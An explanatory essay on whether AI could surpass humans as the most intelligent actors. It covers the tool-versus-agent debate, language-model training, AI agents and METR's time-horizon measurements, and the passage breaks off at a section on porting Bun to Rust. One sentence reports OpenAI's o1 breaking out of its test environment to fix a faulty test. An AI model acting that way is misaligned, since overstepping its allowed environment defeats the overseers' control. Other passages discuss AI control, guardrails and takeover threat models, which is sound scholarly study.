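# Whether AI could outthink humans and replace them as the most intelligent actors

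## The claim that humans could stop being the most intelligent actors

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes thought when a person does it, such as translating a letter, planning a route or proving a theorem. Researchers have usually measured these machines against people because people are the most intelligent actors known. Since the 1950s, some of those researchers have argued that AI could come to think better than people across the whole range of things people think about, and could work without waiting for a person to choose each step. Humans would then no longer be the most intelligent actors on Earth.

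### The argument in four premises

A reader can accept one part of this claim and doubt another, so it helps to set the parts out.

1. Earlier tools needed a human operator. (A tool serves a purpose that someone else has chosen. Its operator is the person who sets its aim, starts it, chooses the steps, checks the result or stops it.)
2. Advanced AI can direct itself, which means that it can choose subgoals, steps and corrections without a person deciding each one.
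3. AI can exceed human cognitive ability (the ability to do thinking tasks) across domains, and not only in some.
4. Human groups, and people who use AI, will not keep pace.

Therefore humans lose the position of most intelligent actor.

The claim is about actors, so it needs the premises about operators and self-direction. A machine that gave better answers than any expert, but only when asked, would be a tool. The person asking would still decide which questions mattered and what to do with the answers. Similarly, a bulldozer is far stronger than its driver, but nobody thinks it has taken the driver's place. Self-direction comes in degrees, so premise 2 can be true of one task and false of another.

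Premise 3 is about breadth. Calculators beat everybody at arithmetic, and in *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists that fact among the reasons AI researchers have given him for not worrying about superhuman AI. He replies that arithmetic and intelligence are different things. Two common terms describe AI with broader abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) pointed out, and some writers define superintelligence more strictly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it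 with present methods, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in *all* capacities, including economic and military ones. Premise 3 needs more than AGI and somewhat less than superintelligence, since a modest lead over the most capable people would be enough if it held in every area.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Companies, not individuals, design airliners. An AI could outthink every individual, meaning it could reach better conclusions or plans on the same problem, and still fall short of a large laboratory or a government. People can also use AI to improve their own thinking. So someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

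Read strictly, the argument also supports only the claim that humans *could* lose their position, because premises 2 and 3 concern what AI *can* do. What is possible often doesn't happen, because nobody builds the technology or because governments forbid it. Anyone who says that humans will lose their position, or already have, needs evidence about what developers have built and how people use it.

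### Consciousness, hostility and control

A person can accept all four premises without believing that AI is conscious. Russell defines humans as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and he applies the same definition to machines. A machine could meet that definition whether or not it has subjective experience.

The argument also does not imply that AI would be hostile. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), a magazine article based on his book, Russell quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because engineers made it a better driver. If the thesis is right, great intelligence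 is not evidence of either ill will or goodwill.

According to The Next Web, Russell asks whether humans can keep both their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Humans might lose their supremacy in intelligence and still run their own affairs, just as a chess coach whose pupil now beats her may still decide when lessons start. They might also lose both, and settling which would happen takes arguments about power as well as intelligence.

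### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, made the claim on the radio in 1951, including on the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, his talk for that programme, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He thought that they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

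The other was a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?*, in which Turing gave his reasons for taking thinking machines seriously. He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that it can replace any other machine that takes in data and later prints out results. It only has to calculate what the other machine would have printed. If a brain is a machine of this sort, a computer with the right programme will behave like a brain.

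Turing acknowledged what this assumed. The behaviour of a brain had to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such prediction. The computer also needed enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. The biggest problem was that nobody knew what programme to write. Turing compared this to having to write a treatise on family life on Mars while on a desert island, with no paper and nothing to put on it.

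He also addressed the objection that a machine only does what somebody tells it to do. Ada Lovelace had written about a century earlier that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could originate nothing. Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951, when mathematicians planned each calculation in full beforehand, but he denied that people could use them only in this way. A programmer can give a machine orders without knowing what will follow from them, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If something interesting and unexpected followed, Turing was inclined to credit the machine with having originated it. This is an early and fairly weak form of premise 2, because a machine can surprise its programmer without choosing its own steps.

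He raised the possibility of superiority only near the end of the talk, saying that "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". The universality argument supports only parity with a brain. The talk gives no separate argument that a machine could exceed one, only the remark that no bounds can be set to what a machine might imitate. He was more careful about control than in his other radio appearance. Even if people kept the upper hand by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He therefore treated losing first place in intelligence as separate from losing control. He thought that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within the next millennium.

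Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares the machine with an individual and leaves open whether it would also surpass a whole profession or country, which premise 4 addresses. Good was hopeful about such a machine, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, quotes his mistaken forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth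 century. That mistake is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not affect the premises.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) moved the comparison from individuals to species. In Bostrom's account, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains. Oxford University Press's description of the book adds that human smartness produced bulldozers and knives that outdo any animal's muscles or teeth. Bostrom argues that if machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would depend on them, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. The analogy assumes that intelligence caused human dominance, and a critic could give more of the credit to population size, language or accumulated culture.

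Five years later, Russell asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. He wrote that their goal had always been human-level or superhuman AI, and that they had given little or no thought to the consequences of reaching it. He considered success within the next few years quite unlikely, since several breakthroughs had to come first, but he still wanted people to plan for machines that far exceed humans' ability to make decisions in the real world.

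### How developers train a language model

The present debate centres on language models, which are programs that produce text. Two older guesses about them have held up rather well. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and Turing believed that programming a machine to think would be a lot like teaching. A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers known as weights. Developers set these weights by training the model rather than writing its abilities in by hand.

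Training begins with prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, which for a text of T tokens is

penalty = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token *t* | all the tokens before it).

Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. The training program uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would lower the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens of books, web pages and computer code. Much of this text is hard to predict without some grasp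 of its subject. For example, a model that has learned how to add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that has learned only what sums look like.

After this stage, a model continues text, so it may well answer a question with a list of more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

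The developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and have it make several attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each passing attempt counts for +0.75 (its score minus the average) and each failing attempt for −0.25. The training program changes the weights to make the token sequences in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. Over very many problems, the model learns to produce longer reasoning, check intermediate results and drop approaches that fail, because attempts that do these things pass more often.

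The two kinds of training have different implications for premise 3. Prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while reinforcement learning on tasks rewards a correct result, including one that no person has found. But reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where results can be checked reliably and with little effort, which isn't possible for many questions, such as whether to take a job or how to settle a strike. This kind of training would therefore probably produce uneven abilities, with a system far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

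### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To let it take actions, developers put it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness. It chooses an action, uses a tool, receives the result and continues until it stops or someone stops it.

Say a woman has a dental appointment on the day of a work trip. She asks an AI agent to move the appointment to the following week and gives it access to her calendar, email and a web browser.

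1. The harness sends the model her request together with a list of the tools and how to call them.
2. The model produces a short piece of text in a fixed format that amounts to "read the calendar for next week". The harness recognises the format, runs the calendar program and adds the result to the text so far.
3. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. This time the output is a command to open the dentist's booking page, which shows free times on Tuesday at 10:00 and Friday at 8:30.
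4. The calendar has a meeting on Tuesday at 10:00. The model's next output selects Friday and fills in the form.
5. The website rejects the form because the phone number is missing. That error message goes into the text as well, and the model's next output is a search of her old emails for the number, followed by a second try.
6. A confirmation arrives by email. The model outputs a command to update the calendar and a message telling her the new time, with no further tool call, and the loop ends.

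She set the aim and decided what the agent could access. The agent did other parts of an operator's job when it chose Friday and handled the phone number without her knowing. She could have kept more of those decisions by having the harness ask for her approval before it sent any form. The same loop could run for more than six steps and on tasks that don't involve dentists. With a vaguer aim, more tools and more time, the model would make many more decisions, and an unnoticed mistake would be more likely.

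### Opinion in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported, while Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was arriving. In a post reprinted by NDTV, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that this was a strange kind of superintelligence if it still could not master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denied that there was any risk of superintelligence coming. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that AI had crossed a threshold in research but that human researchers still set the agenda.

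## Whether earlier tools needed an operator and AI does not

The best-known statement of the first two premises comes from Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. He told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not just another tool (transcript in dig.watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said that a person holding a knife decides whether to make a salad or commit a murder with it, while AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself.

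*‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Harari also told a London festival that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated essay for a bookseller, Harari adds that the printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, whereas AI can do both. He argues that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself, while a tool leaves decisions to people.

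In 2023 Harari called AI a tool, the first in history that could make decisions. He later denied that it was a tool but kept the claim about decisions, and at Davos he extended that claim to institutions. The law in some countries treats a corporation or a Hindu god as a person, but executives, shareholders or trustees make the decisions. He expects that AI will soon be able to run a corporation without any of them.

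These examples involve different decisions. The knife's owner chooses a purpose, the people who bombed Hiroshima chose whether and when to use a weapon, and a printing press needs somebody to write the book. A machine could take over one of these decisions and leave people the others. The printing press is Harari's strongest example because language models do write commentaries, and the knife is his weakest because that contrast requires AI to choose its own purpose.

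Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, responded to a similar remark that Harari made on The Daily Show. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that agents act with forethought, intention, self-reaction and self-reflection, and that machines are not currently capable of these. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the same four terms for human agency. Roughly, an agent anticipates results, commits to a plan, regulates its own conduct as it goes, and examines its own thinking and purposes. Margaryan also cites Thomas Fuchs, who argues that when people credit machines with agency, the power really goes to whoever designs and controls the machines.

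She asserts in her article that machines lack the four features, but she doesn't test any machine for them. Some of these features are easier to find in software than others. The agent that moved the dental appointment read an error message, looked for the missing phone number and tried again, which is at least a limited kind of self-reaction. Nothing suggests that it reflected on whether the appointment was worth keeping. She also spends much of the article advising people to keep AI firmly under human control. Harari could agree with that advice, and it would be unnecessary if a machine could do nothing without an operator.

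### The five functions of an operator

Margaryan quotes the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work. His division of labour suggests making the dispute more precise by asking which of an operator's five functions a machine has taken over.

| Device | Setting the aim | Starting | Choosing the steps | Checking and correcting | Stopping |
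|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Thermostat | Person picks a temperature | Device turns the heating on | Designer fixed them: on or off | Device | Device turns the heating off |
| Land mine | Whoever laid it | The victim's footstep | Designer fixed them | Nobody | Nobody, once it goes off |
| Autopilot | Pilot enters a course | Pilot | Device moves the controls | Device, with the pilot watching | Pilot, or the device disconnects |
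| Trading algorithm | Firm | Firm starts the program, which places each order | Program, within coded rules | Program, with staff watching totals | Firm or a preset limit |
| Chess engine | Programmers: win the game | Person | Engine, among legal moves | Engine, after each reply | End of the game, or a person |
| AI agent | Person, sometimes vaguely | Person, a timer or another program | Model, including subgoals and choice of tools | Model, with a person if she wants to | Model, a preset limit or a person |

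A hammer does nothing without a person, but many other tools work without an operator. A thermostat adjusts the heating all night while the household sleeps. A land mine can explode decades after the soldiers who buried it went home, without any human deciding to set it off, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima required a human decision. Ordinary software often acts without an operator too. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), pointed out that a computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval and a car changes its fuel mix without its driver's. He also mentioned high-frequency trading programs, which place orders on a timescale of microseconds.

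A person who can stop a device may not do so in time. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Staff could have switched it off at any moment, but first they had to work out what was wrong.

Read strictly, premise 1 is false. Devices had taken over starting, checking and stopping long before language models existed. A person still had to set the aim, and also had to choose the steps unless a designer had fixed the possible steps in advance. A thermostat has two possible steps, turning the heating on and turning it off. A chess engine usually has a few dozen legal moves to choose from and may well pick one that no grandmaster considered, but it can't act outside the game. The online essay *AGI isn't just a technology* accordingly puts a chess program at the limited end of a spectrum of agency.

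An AI agent has no fixed list of actions. Its next action can be any text that its harness will accept, including a program it has just written, and the same model can book a dentist appointment or look for a software bug. To do either, it has to set subgoals that nobody wrote down. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. The testers had set the goal, but no one had planned for that step. AI agents are new in that they choose their own steps across many kinds of task, however well or badly present ones do it.

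In every row of the table, a person set the aim, which is a problem for Harari's comparison with a knife. But this is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent could do something terrible as a step towards a harmless aim. The line between an aim and a subgoal also depends on how much the person specified. Someone who tells an agent to reduce her heating bill has set an aim, but she has left the agent to choose between installing insulation, switching to a cheaper supplier and keeping the house cold.

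### Whether self-direction requires real agency

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this makes a machine an agent. Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive of the well-known answers. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he observed that people can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer uses the third method. She knows nothing about its circuits, but she expects it to take her queen because it "wants" to win and "sees" that the queen is undefended. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. He accepted that even a thermostat then has them in a very minimal way, and his critics regard that as a reason to reject the theory.

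Luciano Floridi grants machines agency but not intelligence. In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders counted a system as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules governing those changes. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that language models can act successfully without being intelligent. On this view, premise 2 may well be true, but premise 3 describes AI in the wrong terms.

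Other accounts of agency require an agent to have its own goals. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an agent must be an individual that acts on its surroundings according to norms arising from its own existence. By this definition, a bacterium that swims towards sugar counts as an agent, because it will die if it fails to feed itself. An AI agent booking a dental appointment has nothing at stake, so it does not qualify. Margaryan's account is closer to this one than to Dennett's, though hers would also exclude the bacterium.

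Self-direction in premise 2 concerns who chose the subgoals, steps and corrections, so it doesn't depend on whether Dennett, Floridi or Barandiaran is right. All three could agree that the agent, not a person, selected Friday at 8:30. Similarly, if an AI agent emptied a company's accounts, the company would lose the same amount of money whether or not the agent had goals of its own.

The disagreement matters more for the conclusion. If only a being with its own goals can be an *actor*, humans would remain the most intelligent actors even if AI could plan better than anyone, but only by definition. That status would mean more if people also kept choosing the aims, and whether they would depends partly on how developers build AI.

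### Proposals to keep AI a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes the difference between an agent and a tool as one line in a program. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool shows the user what the action is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well. Programmers can leave out the execution step as long as they can separate it from the calculation.

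The AI proposes the steps, while a person sets the aim and decides whether to start. Karnofsky considered the objection that such an AI would need to act to collect data, and answered that it could recommend collecting more data and explain why. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop them.

Yudkowsky's best objection is that the user may be unable to check what the machine displays. Suppose the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the user asks why, the honest answer may be a calculation that no human can check, so she must either trust it or give up the cure. Requiring the answer to convince her makes the problem worse, because the program then searches for whatever convinces her. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader who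 imagined asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and near, the patient kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Karnofsky's proposal keeps a person in charge of starting any action, but that protects her only to the extent that she can check the machine's answer.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools of this kind would not last, first of all because people slow them down. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

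1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

This cannot exceed 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. If a human overseer takes up half the time of a trading decision, the firm can at most double its speed, and a rival without an overseer will beat it. The argument is weaker for slow decisions. If an AI takes a day to draw up a plan and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve it, removing the manager saves only about 1% of the time. But if the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about 14 minutes, and the manager's review then takes up about half the total.

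People can also make a tool's results worse. In advanced chess, where humans play with engine help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later the players mostly selected among the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described the same progression in his own work. He first writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable.

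Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by only giving answers.

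The best objection is that these are very different kinds of action. Picking its own training examples, or playing Go against a copy of itself, does not give a program access to anyone's bank account. Developers could use such methods in training and release a system that only answers questions. Language models also learn much of what they know by predicting fixed text, which requires no freedom to act. The intelligence argument therefore proves less than Gwern intends. His economic argument has held up better, as AI companies now sell agents to customers who want work done. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but he expects the economic pressure to continue.

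K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepted that people would build AI agents but denied that progress had to come from them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. Agents would be one of many products, and customers could do without them. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as something that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns better than any native speaker but has no wish to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

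The strongest objection to Drexler is that some customers want an unbounded system. A company can buy translation, accounting and market research as separate services, but someone who wants more money and doesn't care how he gets it would rather have one system that works out how. AI development has also favoured general models over collections of specialised ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. He has a point, because an agent that moves one appointment and then stops is a bounded service. But its bounds are mostly settings in the harness, which a user can quickly loosen.

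A more recent proposal tries to build the restraint into the model. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing all those theories together:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

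The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would have no goals in the world and would express its uncertainty openly. They want to use it for research and as a guardrail on agents. For example, an agent in a hospital might propose changing the dose from a drug pump. If one theory, with probability 0.8, gives the change a 1% chance of harming the patient, and a rival theory, with probability 0.2, gives it a 50% chance, the combined risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10.8%. With a limit of 5% set by the hospital, the guardrail would block the change, even though the more probable theory puts the risk at only 1%.

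This partly answers Yudkowsky, because the system's training would reward accurate probabilities rather than answers that people find convincing. The system would still have to get the probabilities right in unfamiliar situations, where errors are hardest to notice. A system without goals can also supply the intelligence for one that has them. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could ask which action would most probably make a profit by Friday, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. Developers turned language models into agents with a similar loop, so Bengio's design would remain a tool only if its owners controlled what other people connected to it.

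## How far present AI systems direct their own work

Most agents that companies now sell have none of the restraints Bengio proposes, and people already give them long tasks. Researchers can therefore test how much of that work an agent can do by itself. The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date).

METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

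### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR introduced a suite of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a clear standard of success that a program can check.

METR times the tasks by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

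An agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task that takes people *t* minutes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The fitting program picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 120 minutes and β at 1, an agent would have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute one, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

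A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, and METR (2026) has warned against reading it as the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

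These tests cover only some of an operator's functions. METR sets the aim, starts each run and decides what counts as success. The agent chooses the steps, corrects its mistakes if it notices them, and decides when it has finished. A longer horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can do those things on harder tasks, but the tests don't measure whether it could pick a task worth doing.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

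| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR evaluated it in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

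The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). They have wide margins of error, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Progress does seem to have sped up, but some of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024.

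In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep curves. According to METR's post on the impact of modelling assumptions (2026), the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which moved the 50% point for strong models towards longer tasks. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 11 hours 59 minutes from the 14.5 hours that newsletters such as Natural20 had reported. The January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction, so they are probably somewhat too high.

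Even the corrected method gives odd results near the top of the scale. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. This happened because the fitted curve was no longer stretched to account for a few failures on easy tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was very good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

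When METR added Mythos Preview to its page in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours on its task suite are unreliable. Only 31 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. If a model passes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The figure for Mythos Preview is good evidence that the model's ability exceeds what the suite can measure, but it doesn't establish by how much.

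A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The growth in time horizons since early 2025 is therefore more impressive than it first appears, and the earlier growth is less so.

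METR has since updated the suite. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

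### Why a long horizon does not mean reliable work

Few people would delegate a job with an even chance of failing. They would want to know how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success drops below, say, 80%. That length depends on how agents fail.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Success then has a half-life, much like a radioactive substance. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

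*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 in Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of *t* = *H* × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32*H*. METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older suite, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where Ord's model predicts 44. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

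The shape of METR's curve may account for part of the gap. In its March analysis, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's.

Better evidence against a constant risk of failure comes from repeated attempts at the same task, and it doesn't depend on any curve. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. If every run had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six on only about one task in 64. Whether it failed evidently depended more on the task than on luck.

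Retrying a failed task helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, but an agent that always fails the same third of its tasks can never complete more than two thirds of them. The person delegating the work usually can't tell beforehand which tasks will fail. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of nearly five hours. Someone who left it alone with half-hour tasks should still have expected about one in five to go wrong.

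Newer models are more reliable. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human four hours. Naam criticizes such charts, though, and compares them with records OpenAI and Google have published of how AI performs on their own staff's research tasks. On those tasks, the 80% horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

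Some of this difference arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes. An expert who knows the field may need a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take, so the same job counts as much shorter inside a company. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to the latest models and finds gaps of 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, which are too large for differences in human speed alone to explain. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, whereas a researcher's request may have neither. METR accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The company records are probably the better guide for deciding how long to leave an agent alone in an ordinary office.

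### The port of Bun to Rust

Some very long jobs do suit agents. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, in a programming language called Zig. He grew tired of worrying about crashes, many of which came from mistakes in handling memory, so he had Claude translate Bun into Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes before a program runs. He describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published on 8 July. Sumner was working for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

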